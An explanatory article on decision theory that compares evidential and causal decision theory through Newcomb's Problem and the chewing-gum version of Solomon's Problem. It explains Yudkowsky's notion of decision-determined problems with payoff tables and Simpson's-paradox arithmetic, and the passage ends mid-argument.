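# Decision-determined problems: when payoff differences reflect the decision rather than the background problem

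## What are Newcomb's Problem and Solomon's Problem, and why do they divide decision theorists?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when their outcomes are uncertain. A decision-determined problem is a dilemma in which an agent's outcome depends on which decision it makes and on no other fact about the agent, such as its genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) used the term in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a monograph from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to address a question philosophers had argued over for four decades. The question is how to tell whether agents who come away from a dilemma richer than others chose better or benefited from something in the dilemma that had nothing to do with choosing. Most of the difficulty goes back to two puzzles, Newcomb's Problem and Solomon's Problem.

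### Newcomb's Problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's Problem in 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 essay. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever she finds. Some time earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside; if it expected her to take both, it left that box empty. The predictor has since left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which 99% of the predictor's past forecasts of this kind were right.

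| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The puzzle depends on many detailed conditions, most of which the statistician Radford Neal (2026) spells out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not look into the future. Nobody touches the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the chooser then has plenty of time to think. If she did all her thinking beforehand, it might influence the forecast, and the two sides would have much less to disagree about. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build, and she cares only about the money.

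The predictor must also be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. If 99% of people took one box, a predictor that forecast "one box" for everybody would be right 99% of the time without any skill, and someone planning to take two could learn nothing from its record.

### How each theory reaches its answer

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To apply it, one multiplies each payoff by its probability given that one performs the act in question, and adds up the results. With the 99% predictor:

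- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theorist takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. The predictor doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. If its accuracy is *R*, one-boxing is worth *R* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *R* exceeds 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this threshold themselves after Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his column in 1973, and Nozick discussed their letters the next year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The low threshold matters to Neal because he argues that an experimenter could build a good enough predictor today from ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose.

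Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) gave an early formal statement of it, in which the agent asks what would happen if she performed each act. In Newcomb's Problem, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one in either case. The agent gets $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't.

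That reasoning is an instance of the dominance principle. If one act has a better result than another in every state of the world, and the choice has no causal effect on the state, then one should take the better act. The causal theorist reaches the same conclusion by calculating expected values. Let *p* be the chooser's probability that the million is in the box. Her choice can't change whether it is there, so she uses the same *p* for both acts. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

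Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which option would be better for the chooser. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million, so the chooser can work out the advice without seeing the signal, or even having a friend. An evidential theorist has to go against advice that she knows any fully informed well-wisher would give her.

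Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses statistical notation to express the difference between the theories. For an act *a*, the evidential value is E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among agents who do *a*. The causal value is E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do *a*. An agent works with her own estimates of these averages. The averages can differ whenever a third factor helps explain both the act and the outcome.

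Dominance reasoning is sometimes fallacious. Schwarz describes a student who notices that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she will have had more fun if she doesn't study. She concludes that she shouldn't study, overlooking that studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the columns of the table are independent of the acts, and theorists disagree about what "independent" should mean. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, which means that each column must have the same probability whichever act one supposes. Causal theorists require only that the acts have no influence on the columns. Newcomb's table meets the causal requirement but is far from meeting the evidential one.

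One can also redraw the table, as Nozick did in 1974, so that its columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing pays more in the first column ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and less in the second ($0 against $1,001,000), so neither act dominates. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright think this table is misleading. They argue that a probability that shifts with the act normally matters because the shift is a sign that the act influences the state, and that somebody who knows there is no influence should ignore it. But they say they would take one box themselves if they could not rule out some influence on the prediction.

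Of the first 148 letters *Scientific American* received, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the others called the conditions impossible, and five proposed to cheat. Neal, writing fifty-seven years after Nozick's essay, still finds no consensus among professionals. He would take both boxes with any predictor that could be built now. He would take one box if the predictor simulated people's thoughts so faithfully that the chooser couldn't tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and he thinks causal decision theory gives that answer too.

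### Solomon's Problem

Newcomb's Problem favors EDT for anyone who wants more money, but causal theorists have their own puzzle in Gibbard and Harper's Solomon's Problem. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, but he wants even more to keep his throne. He knows that rulers are either charismatic or uncharismatic. Uncharismatic rulers often send for other people's wives and often lose their thrones to revolts, while both are rare among charismatic rulers. But Solomon also knows that sending for the wife does not cause the revolt. In Yudkowsky's retelling, subjects overthrow uncharismatic rulers because of their sneaky and ignoble bearing, which these rulers would have whether or not they sent for other people's wives.

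A causal theorist tells Solomon to send for the woman, because his charisma is already fixed and abstaining won't give him more. An evidential theorist, at least on the standard reading of EDT, tells him to abstain, because learning that he had sent for her would be bad news about what sort of ruler he is, and so about his prospects. Abstaining would be auspicious but not efficacious, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

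In the best-known other version of Solomon's Problem, a gene or a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. A person thinks that she has an 80% chance of cancer given that she smokes and a 20% chance given that she doesn't. Her evidential value for smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and for refraining it is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so according to EDT she should refrain. CDT uses the same chance of cancer, *c*, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10*c* and refraining is worth −10*c*, so smoking is better by 1 whatever the value of *c*.

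Yudkowsky prefers a version with chewing gum and throat abscesses, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find that hard to forget. Sjölander describes the smoking version as relatively uncontroversial, whereas Newcomb's Problem is controversial. Some defenders of EDT use an argument known as the tickle defence to deny that their theory leads to abstaining. They generally believe that the argument also leads to taking two boxes in Newcomb's Problem, so it gives one-boxers little support.

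### Nozick's challenge

Gibbard and Harper remark in passing that Newcomb's paradox "has the same structure as the case of Solomon". If "charismatic" replaces the million being in the box in Newcomb's table, and "send for the wife" replaces "take both boxes", the pattern of better and worse outcomes stays the same. In both problems, the large prize depends on a background fact that the agent's choice cannot change. One of the available acts adds a small prize, but choosing it is evidence that the agent will not get the large one.

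If the remark is right, a consistent person has to treat the cases alike. She can take both boxes and smoke, as causal theorists recommend, or take one box and refrain from smoking, as evidential theorists recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent cannot both one-box and smoke. This is awkward because Yudkowsky and Soares expect that combination to earn the most over many rounds of both problems.

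Nozick had seen the difficulty in 1969 and turned it into a challenge. He favoured taking two boxes but doubted that his arguments would persuade anybody, so he compared Newcomb's Problem with cases in which he thought the answer was plain. In one, which he retold in his 1974 column, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and he also carried an inherited tendency towards the scholarly life. T had neither. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

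One-boxers follow the dominance principle in the disease case, even though the man's choice is evidence about his genes, but abandon it in Newcomb's Problem because the choice is evidence about what is in the box. The challenge for them is to explain why a predictor, unlike a gene, makes dominance the wrong guide.

Nozick warned that one can't settle a hard case just by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the one hard and the other easy might also be a reason to answer them differently. Whoever offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case is less clear, and that explanation must not itself give a reason for a different answer. He held the other side to the same rule when some readers wrote that Newcomb's Problem was equivalent to a game in which the chooser moves first and in the open, where taking one box is obviously correct.

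Yudkowsky's preliminary answer to the challenge uses reasoning that a causal theorist can accept. Suppose people could make resolutions that they were unable to break. Before the predictor examined her, a follower of CDT would gladly resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in. She would see no point in resolving to avoid gum, since no resolution changes a gene. If the two problems had the same structure, it would be odd for her to want to bind herself in one and not the other. This does not show that one-boxing is right, since Nozick's question concerns someone who made no resolution and faces boxes that the predictor has already filled. But it does give a reason to question Gibbard and Harper's remark.

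One-boxers also ask why two-boxers, if they are so smart, don't have millions. David Lewis, a two-boxer, used this taunt as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He replied that there were no millions to be had when he and other two-boxers chose. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply is adequate.

The one-boxers' taunt that they end up richer has a parallel in Solomon's Problem. Rulers who leave other men's wives alone keep their thrones more often, and in the smoking story people who refrain get less cancer, yet hardly anyone thinks the comparison counts against Solomon. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining what performing well means. The same complaint applies to one-boxers who cite their greater wealth. The question is when one group's better outcomes show that its members made better choices.

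## What makes a problem decision-determined?

Anyone can design a dilemma that leaves foolish agents richer than sensible ones. One of Yudkowsky's examples in *Timeless Decision Theory* is the Alphabetical Box, which favours agents who choose by alphabetical order. Another is a predictor that punishes agents for using some decision theory, Q. Agents who use Q will do worse with this predictor than others do, but that is no evidence that Q leads to bad choices.

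Yudkowsky and Soares consider a decision rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. The rule does poorly in most situations, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it and punishes everyone else. Someone could construct a similar dilemma to favor any theory. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. No theory can therefore do best in every possible dilemma.

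In all these cases, imitating the winners' choices doesn't help. Suppose someone wins a prize for choosing alphabetically, which leads her to take an apple rather than a pear. Someone else takes the apple because she likes apples, and gets no prize. They made the same choice, so the choice can't explain why only one of them won. In Newcomb's Problem, by contrast, a person might take one box because she follows EDT, because she misread the instructions or because she distrusts transparent boxes. In each case, a good enough predictor will have foreseen her choice and put the million in the opaque box.

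### Payoff tables and algorithm-invariance

Two small examples from *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky 2017) show what is odd about the alphabetical cases. In the first, an agent gets $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. In the second, it gets $10 for choosing X only if it chose X because X comes earlier in the alphabet. An agent that chose X for any other reason, such as wanting money, gets nothing. Suppose Y also pays nothing here.

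| | Ordinary offer | Alphabetical offer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X | $10 | $10 for alphabetical choosers, $0 for others |
| Choose Y | $0 | $0 |

An ordinary payoff table has a row for each decision, a column for each state of the world and a single outcome in each cell. Anyone who draws such a table assumes that two agents who make the same decision in the same state get the same outcome, however they reached the decision. If the agent's reasoning also affected the outcome, a cell could need two payoffs. A dilemma is algorithm-invariant if it gives the same payoff for the same decision, whatever reasoning produced it. Causal and evidential theorists both use an ordinary table for Newcomb's Problem, so they share some of this assumption even though they disagree about which row to pick.

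Adding columns to the alphabetical table for "the agent chooses alphabetically" and "the agent doesn't" would give each cell one payoff again. But an agent who changed her way of choosing would move to a different column, so she couldn't judge the change by comparing rows.

A single payoff in each cell is also not enough for algorithm-invariance, because the way an agent thinks might affect how likely each column is. Sjölander noticed this when he compared CDT with his own "personal decision theory", on which each agent maximises her own expected utility rather than the average for the population. Both theories tell everybody to take two boxes in Newcomb's Problem, but their adherents might earn different amounts, because one group might be more "opaque" to the predictor, which would then mistakenly put the million in for them more often.

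Suppose the predictor recognises 99% of the two-boxers who follow one theory but only 90% of those who follow the other. The first group averages $11,000 and the second averages $101,000, although everyone in both groups takes both boxes. Sjölander rules this out by explicitly assuming that if two theories dictate the same act for everybody, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either theory.

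### The strong form of the condition

Some dilemmas satisfy algorithm-invariance but still don't reward good choices. For example, a predictor might go by education alone, leaving the opaque box empty for graduates and putting $1,000,000 in it for everyone else. Two graduates who take only the opaque box for different reasons both find it empty, so their reasoning doesn't affect what they get. Sjölander's assumption also holds here because, as he points out, it holds trivially whenever an agent's decision theory has no effect on the forecast. Yet if a graduate and a non-graduate both take only the opaque box, the graduate gets $0 and the non-graduate gets $1,000,000, although neither chose better than the other.

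Yudkowsky's definition therefore restricts the whole mechanism, the procedure that computes each agent's outcome. A problem is decision-determined if no step of the mechanism uses any property of the agent except her decision-type, which is the sort of choice she makes at a given decision point, whether or not she has made it yet. The steps may use facts about the rest of the world, such as how much money is in the transparent box, but not her genes, schooling or reasons. They can't use her decision algorithm either, so the strong form includes algorithm-invariance.

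The condition is easier to see in symbols, though the notation is not Yudkowsky's. In a decision-determined problem,

outcome = *M*(decision, chance),

where *M* is the mechanism and "chance" stands for any random events in it. In a problem that is not decision-determined,

outcome = *M*(decision, background feature, chance),

where the background feature is some other property of the agent that the mechanism uses.

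The first formula maps decisions to outcomes in the same way for everybody, while the second has a separate mapping for each value of the background feature. With the predictor that uses education, graduates get $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, while non-graduates get $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Anyone who compares a graduate's winnings with a non-graduate's is therefore comparing people who faced different payoffs.

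### Newcomb's mechanism step by step

Suppose the predictor prepares the boxes at 7AM, the chooser makes her choice at 8AM, and the predictor is never wrong. The mechanism then works like this:

1. At 7AM the predictor works out what the chooser will do at 8AM. If she will take one box, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she will take both, it leaves that box empty.
2. Nobody touches the boxes for an hour.
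3. At 8AM she chooses. If she takes one box, she gets what is in the opaque box. If she takes both, she gets that and the $1,000.

The mechanism uses her decision-type twice, at 7AM and at 8AM, and uses no other fact about her. She doesn't choose until 8AM, so Yudkowsky needs a term that covers decisions not yet made. (Problems whose mechanisms use only actions the agent has already taken form a narrower class, the action-determined problems, which excludes Newcomb's problem.) Since both steps use the same decision-type, *M*(one box) = $1,000,000 and *M*(both boxes) = $1,000 for every agent. The other two outcomes in the usual table, $0 and $1,001,000, occur only if the predictor makes a mistake.

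The predictor can't look into the future, so at 7AM it has to examine something other than the choice, such as the chooser's brain or her history. This description might therefore seem to leave out some of what the mechanism uses.

Whether features of the chooser's brain count as background depends on whether they affect the forecast apart from the decision they lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and an accurate predictor to two calculators that are thousands of miles apart. Even if their inner workings are quite unlike, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 unless one of them is faulty. If the predictor's method is accurate in this way, people with very different brains who will all take one box all find the million. The predictor uses their brains as evidence about their decisions, and *M* doesn't need to include them separately. But if some feature of a brain could change the forecast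 while the decision stayed the same, that feature is part of the background and the problem isn't decision-determined.

A causal theorist can accept all of this and still object that nothing the chooser does at 8AM affects what the predictor did at 7AM. The definition doesn't resolve this objection, because it classifies dilemmas by which facts about the agent go into computing the outcome, not by what the agent can cause.

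### Predictors that make mistakes

A predictor that is right only 90% of the time can also satisfy the definition if its mistakes are random. Let *c* be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the chooser, and suppose the predictor is wrong when *c* is above 0.9.

| Decision | *c* up to 0.9 | *c* above 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

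Two people who take one box may receive different amounts, but the problem is still decision-determined because the definition requires only that each decision give everyone the same odds. In the calculator comparison, this kind of mistake is like a cosmic ray striking a circuit.

However, 90% accuracy is not enough by itself to make a problem decision-determined. Suppose a tenth of the population is left-handed, and a predictor is always right about right-handed people and always wrong about left-handed ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, but a right-handed person who takes one box finds the million, while a left-handed person who does the same finds nothing. Their payoffs differ because of handedness, which is a background feature, and not because of their decisions.

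Neal raises a similar worry from the chooser's side. Someone who faces a predictor that is 90% accurate might suspect that she has an unusual trait, shared by less than a tenth of the population, that makes the predictor's success with other people irrelevant to her. She would find this harder to believe if the predictor were 99.99% accurate. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is therefore that, given her choice, nothing she knows while deliberating should change her probability that the forecast is right.

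Neal's condition is close to Yudkowsky's requirement but not the same. If the chooser has no idea that the predictor uses handedness, knowing that she is left-handed may give her no reason to revise that probability, so the dilemma can meet Neal's condition. It still isn't decision-determined, because Yudkowsky's definition concerns the mechanism, whether or not she knows how it works.

Neal also lets these probabilities vary within a small margin, because no real experiment could make them exactly equal. Yudkowsky's definition, read strictly, has no such margin, so most real dilemmas with predictors could satisfy it only approximately. Chance may also enter because a predictor randomises on purpose, not only because it makes mistakes. Neal shows that a predictor sometimes has to randomise to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two.

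### Nozick's rule about coin-flippers

Newcomb's Problem as Nozick first published it is not decision-determined, because the payoff depends on how the chooser decides as well as on what she chooses. In a note to his 1969 essay, he added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin or by letting her choice depend on whether the next object she sees is blue. If two people each take one box, the one who thought the matter through finds a million dollars, while the one who followed a coin flip finds nothing.

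Neal thinks the coin-flip rule is unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* says the coin-flip rule "violates algorithm-independence". It suggests a predictor that can foresee coin flips instead, so that a coin-flipper who ends up taking one box finds the million like everyone else who takes one box.

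Nozick could reply that flipping a coin is itself a decision. If the options are "one box", "both boxes" and "flip a coin", then his predictor treats all coin-flippers alike, and *M* has three rows instead of two. This is a fair reply, and it shows that whether a problem is decision-determined depends partly on how one lists the decisions. But the list must include only what agents choose, not why they choose it. If "take X because it comes first in the alphabet" also counted as a decision, then the Alphabetical Box would be decision-determined, and the definition would no longer exclude the cases that motivated it.

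How one lists the decisions matters even more if the predictor can't foresee the outcome of a random device. In an example of Neal's, half of the choosers use a device that gives them an 80% chance of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 20% chance. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee any individual's result, so it predicts the more likely choice for each group and is right 80% of the time. Everyone in the 80% group finds the opaque box full, whether their devices select one box or two, and everyone in the 20% group finds it empty.

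Two people from different groups can both end up taking one box, yet one gets a million dollars and the other gets nothing. This dilemma is therefore decision-determined if the decision is the probability a person settles on, but not if it is which boxes she finally takes.

Neal mentions a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that treats the probability of taking one box as the decision. If the predictor foresees that somebody will take one box with probability *p*, it puts the million in with probability *p*. Her average payoff is then *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, regardless of who she is or how she arrived at *p*. EDT recommends *p* = 1 and CDT recommends *p* = 0, so the two theories still disagree. The predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half, because somebody who chooses *p* = 0.5 has an even chance of doing the opposite of what it forecast.

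Yudkowsky also requires that a mechanism use only decisions the agent actually faces. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. If a person never meets Newcomb's predictor, her payoff depends on a choice she never gets to make, so the problem is not decision-determined.

### From "Omega" to "fair problems"

The idea is older than the term. Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) was partly a reply to causal theorists who said that the predictor, Omega, rewards irrational people. He rejected the charge because Omega pays everybody it expects to take one box, whichever procedure leads them to that choice. He granted that a powerful being could instead reward people for having a particular gene, whatever they chose. It could also reward people who list their options in English and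 take the last in alphabetical order, but not people who choose the same option for a different reason.

In the same post, he linked the distinction to envy. If Omega rewards genes, it makes sense to envy other people their genes. But he thought people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone while envying only that person's choice, since they could make the same choice themselves. The post didn't name the class of dilemmas to which this advice applies. *Timeless Decision Theory* named and defined it two years later.

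By 2017 the usual word was "fair". Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Accurate beliefs are a further requirement, since an agent with false information about the boxes may do badly however well she reasons, even if the mechanism responds only to her decision.

Calling a problem "fair" also implies that doing worse on it counts against one's reasoning. "Decision-determined" only describes the problem's mechanism, so someone could agree that Newcomb's Problem is decision-determined but deny that it is fair.

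Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, somebody has a copy of Fiona, their imaginary follower of functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while agents who follow other theories might win. Yet the game seems to satisfy the strong form of Yudkowsky's condition, because if the copy goes left, everyone who goes left is punished and no one who goes right is. They still regard the game as unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with how a causal theorist does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to construct such counterpart games in general.

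Yudkowsky's wording in *Fair problem class* is looser than his 2010 definition in one respect, since it allows payoffs in a fair problem to depend on an agent's "choices and policies". A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation that might arise, so it can include decisions the agent never faces.

### A test for decision-determined problems

A problem is decision-determined if the mechanism would give the agent the same outcomes with the same odds whatever else about her changed, as long as her decision stayed the same. For example, changing her genes, education, decision theory or reasons would make no difference unless it also changed her decision.

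The test holds the chooser's final decision fixed. This matters because people in Newcomb's Problem may change their minds after the predictor has filled the boxes. Suppose the predictor reads only what the chooser intends at 7AM. A woman who intends at 7AM to take both boxes, but changes her mind and takes only one at 8AM, will find it empty, while a woman who intended to take one box all along will find the million. They made the same final decision and got different outcomes, so the problem fails the test. It would pass if the predictor could foresee the change of mind.

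A high success rate doesn't guarantee that a problem is decision-determined either. Neal discusses a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show with an oracle called Cassandra, who interviews the contestants and whose predictions are right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins $1,000,000. A philosophy graduate student takes both and wins $1,000. Cassandra asked the student only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and apparently knows that nearly all of them take both boxes.

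If the student takes one box, it is still empty, because Cassandra has learned nothing else about her. The student leaves with nothing for the same decision that won the parent a million, so the game fails the test. Neal also denies that it is a proper Newcomb problem, but his reason is that the student can work out before choosing that the box is empty.

The predictors Neal thinks someone could build today work in much the same way. They sort people into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and base their forecasts on how often people in each category have taken one box. Someone who takes one box has better odds if she belongs to a category where most people do, so these predictors generally fail the test too. A predictor that simulated each person's thoughts accurately enough to predict her decision correctly would pass.

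## Why do gum-avoiders do better in Solomon's Problem without choosing better?

In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum version of Solomon's Problem, people who avoid gum live much longer than people who chew it, even though chewing protects everyone who does it. In the first of the story's two stages, a medical study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't chew. The researchers wonder whether saliva sliding down the throat wears away its defences against bacteria. Most people who read only this study would give up gum.

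Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene called CGTA. The study's death rates look quite different because the researchers counted people with the gene (carriers) separately from people without it.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers a carrier's risk by 10 percentage points and a non-carrier's by 3. A test-tube experiment in the story supports this, since the saliva people produce when they chew kills the bacteria. The researchers guess that natural selection gave carriers a taste for gum because they are so prone to abscesses and gum offers them some protection. Carriers therefore chew gum often and have a high death rate, but chewing doesn't cause their deaths.

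A person who has read both studies should chew gum, whether or not she has the gene. But a friend who heard that she had started chewing would have reason to be alarmed, because most people who chew have the gene.

### A population that fits the table

The figures from the two studies are slightly inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general rule that a group's overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates of its subgroups. Chewers die at a rate of 89% if they carry the gene and 8% if they don't, so their overall death rate can't be 90%. Likewise, the rate among people who don't chew can't be lower than 11%, so it can't be 10%. The two imaginary studies could have sampled slightly different people. The inconsistency doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, but working out how much of the gap is due to the gene requires numbers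 that agree.

Suppose there are 500 carriers, of whom 475 chew, and 500 non-carriers, of whom 25 chew. Applying the second study's rates to them gives these results, with deaths rounded to whole people:

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 423 of 475 die | 2 of 25 die | 425 of 500 die (85%) |
| Don't chew gum | 25 of 25 die | 52 of 475 die | 77 of 500 die (15%) |

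These totals are close to the first study's headline rates. The death rate among chewers is more than five times the rate among people who avoid gum, and about 70 percentage points higher.

But the chewers would make a mistake by copying the group with the better record. If all 500 chewers gave up gum, the 475 carriers among them would face a 99% risk instead of 89%, and the 25 non-carriers would face 11% instead of 8%. About 473 of the 500 would die, instead of 425. If the 500 people who avoid gum started chewing it, their deaths would fall from 77 to about 60. The people who avoid gum are therefore making the worse choice, although far more of them survive.

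### Splitting the gap

The 70-point gap has two parts, one that comes from chewing and one that comes from who chews. The first part is the difference between the outcome if all 1,000 people chewed and the outcome if none did. Half of them are carriers in either case.

- Everyone chews: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% die
- Nobody chews: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% die

Averaged over the whole population, chewing therefore reduces the risk of death by 6.5 points. The death rate is still about 70 points higher among chewers than non-chewers, so differences between the two groups other than chewing must add about 76 points to the chewers' rate.

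Those 76 points come from both groups. Carriers make up 95% of the chewers rather than half, which raises the chewers' death rate by about 36 points, from 48.5% to 85%. They make up only 5% of the people who avoid gum, which lowers that group's rate by about 40 points, from 55% to about 15%.

The same arithmetic shows why causal and evidential theorists give different advice. Yudkowsky gives a formula for each theory, and the two differ only in the probability they use for the gene. An evidential theorist uses the share of chewers who carry the gene (95% here) to judge chewing, and the share of non-chewers who carry it (5%) to judge avoiding gum. She gets death rates of about 85% and 15%, as in the population table, so on the standard reading of EDT she recommends avoiding gum.

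A causal theorist uses the same probability of being a carrier for both acts, as in the smoking case. If that probability is 50%, he calculates a risk of 48.5% for chewing gum and 55% for avoiding it. For any probability *p*, chewing lowers the risk by 3 + 7*p* percentage points, which ranges from 3 for someone sure she isn't a carrier to 10 for someone sure she is, so he always recommends chewing.

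### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Two things are associated in a whole population, but the association disappears or reverses within groups of that population. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described the pattern around 1900, and it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The proportion of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China.

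This reversal can happen only if the dividing factor is related to both the act and the outcome. In the gum story, carriers must be more likely than other people to chew and more likely to die. If carriers and non-carriers chewed equally often, the death rate would be 6.5 points lower among chewers, which is the true benefit of gum. In a randomised trial, a researcher would assign gum by coin toss, which would break the link between gum and the gene, and would find that gum helps.

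The link between the gene and chewing doesn't have to be nearly as strong as in the population above. Suppose that a proportion *q* of the 500 carriers chew, and that the same proportion of the 500 non-carriers avoid gum. The death rate is then 8 + 81*q* per cent among chewers and 99 − 88*q* per cent among non-chewers, so chewers die more often when *q* is above about 0.54. If 55% of carriers and 45% of non-carriers chewed, for example, gum would look slightly harmful. A weak link is enough because the gene adds 81 percentage points to a chewer's risk and 88 to a non-chewer's, while gum never removes more than 10.

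Some people have thought that Simpson's paradox also undermines a basic rule of decision theory, the sure-thing principle. According to this rule, someone who would chew if she knew she had the gene, and would also chew if she knew she didn't, should chew when she doesn't know. The overall death rates seem to give her a reason not to. Malinas, in an article also called *Simpson's Paradox*, calls the supposed counterexamples to the principle spurious. He thinks the paradox is harmless for rational choice, though not for drawing conclusions from data. A causal theorist would agree in the gum story, because the overall rates compare a group made up mostly of carriers with one made up mostly of non-carriers, and chewing doesn't change anyone's genotype.

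### Where the gene enters the mechanism

The procedure that produces each person's outcome has three steps:

1. At conception, a person either inherits CGTA or doesn't.
2. Later she decides whether to chew gum. Most carriers decide to chew and most non-carriers decide not to.
3. She either dies of an abscess or doesn't, with a probability that depends on whether she chews and on whether she has the gene.

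The third step is why the problem is not decision-determined. A person's chance of dying depends on her genotype as well as her decision. If she chews, it is 89% with the gene and 8% without it. The gene is therefore a background feature that gives carriers and non-carriers different payoffs for the same choice.

The second step alone would not stop the problem from being decision-determined. Suppose CGTA gave people a taste for gum and did nothing else, while the risk of an abscess depended only on whether they chewed. The gene would help to explain why some people chewed, but any two chewers would face the same risk, whatever their genes.

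We can't remove the gene from the description by counting it as part of chance. Chewing would then carry an 85% risk of death and avoiding gum a 15% risk, seemingly the same odds for everybody, but nobody in the story faces either risk. A chewer's risk is 89% or 8%, depending on her gene, which was settled before she was born and would stay the same if she gave up gum. For the same reason, handedness couldn't count as chance with the predictor that was always wrong about left-handed people.

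Yudkowsky concludes that the background problem favours people who avoid gum, and that their better record doesn't show that they decided better. Schwarz describes a similar argument that two-boxers make about one-boxers. People who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but a poor passenger wouldn't become rich by buying a more expensive ticket. Likewise, two-boxers argue, one-boxers had better options but didn't choose better. The comparison clearly fits people who avoid gum, since most of them faced a risk of at most 11% whatever they chose, while most chewers faced at least 89%. The dispute is about whether it also fits one-boxers.

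### Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick

The arithmetic alone can't settle that dispute, because a causal theorist can split the gap in Newcomb's Problem in the same way. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. But if we sort people by whether the opaque box held the million, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in both groups. On this split, two-boxers end up $979,000 behind because they gain $1,000 by taking both boxes but average $980,000 less from the opaque box, which rarely holds the million for them.

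The two problems differ in how a person ends up in her group. A carrier inherited CGTA from her parents, and her decision had no effect on which genes she received. A one-boxer finds the million because the predictor worked out what she would decide and filled the box accordingly. Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick's challenge begins with this contrast. To show that it matters even to a causal theorist, he points out that a follower of CDT would want to bind herself in advance in Newcomb's Problem but not in the gum problem. We can calculate how much binding herself would be worth to her in each.

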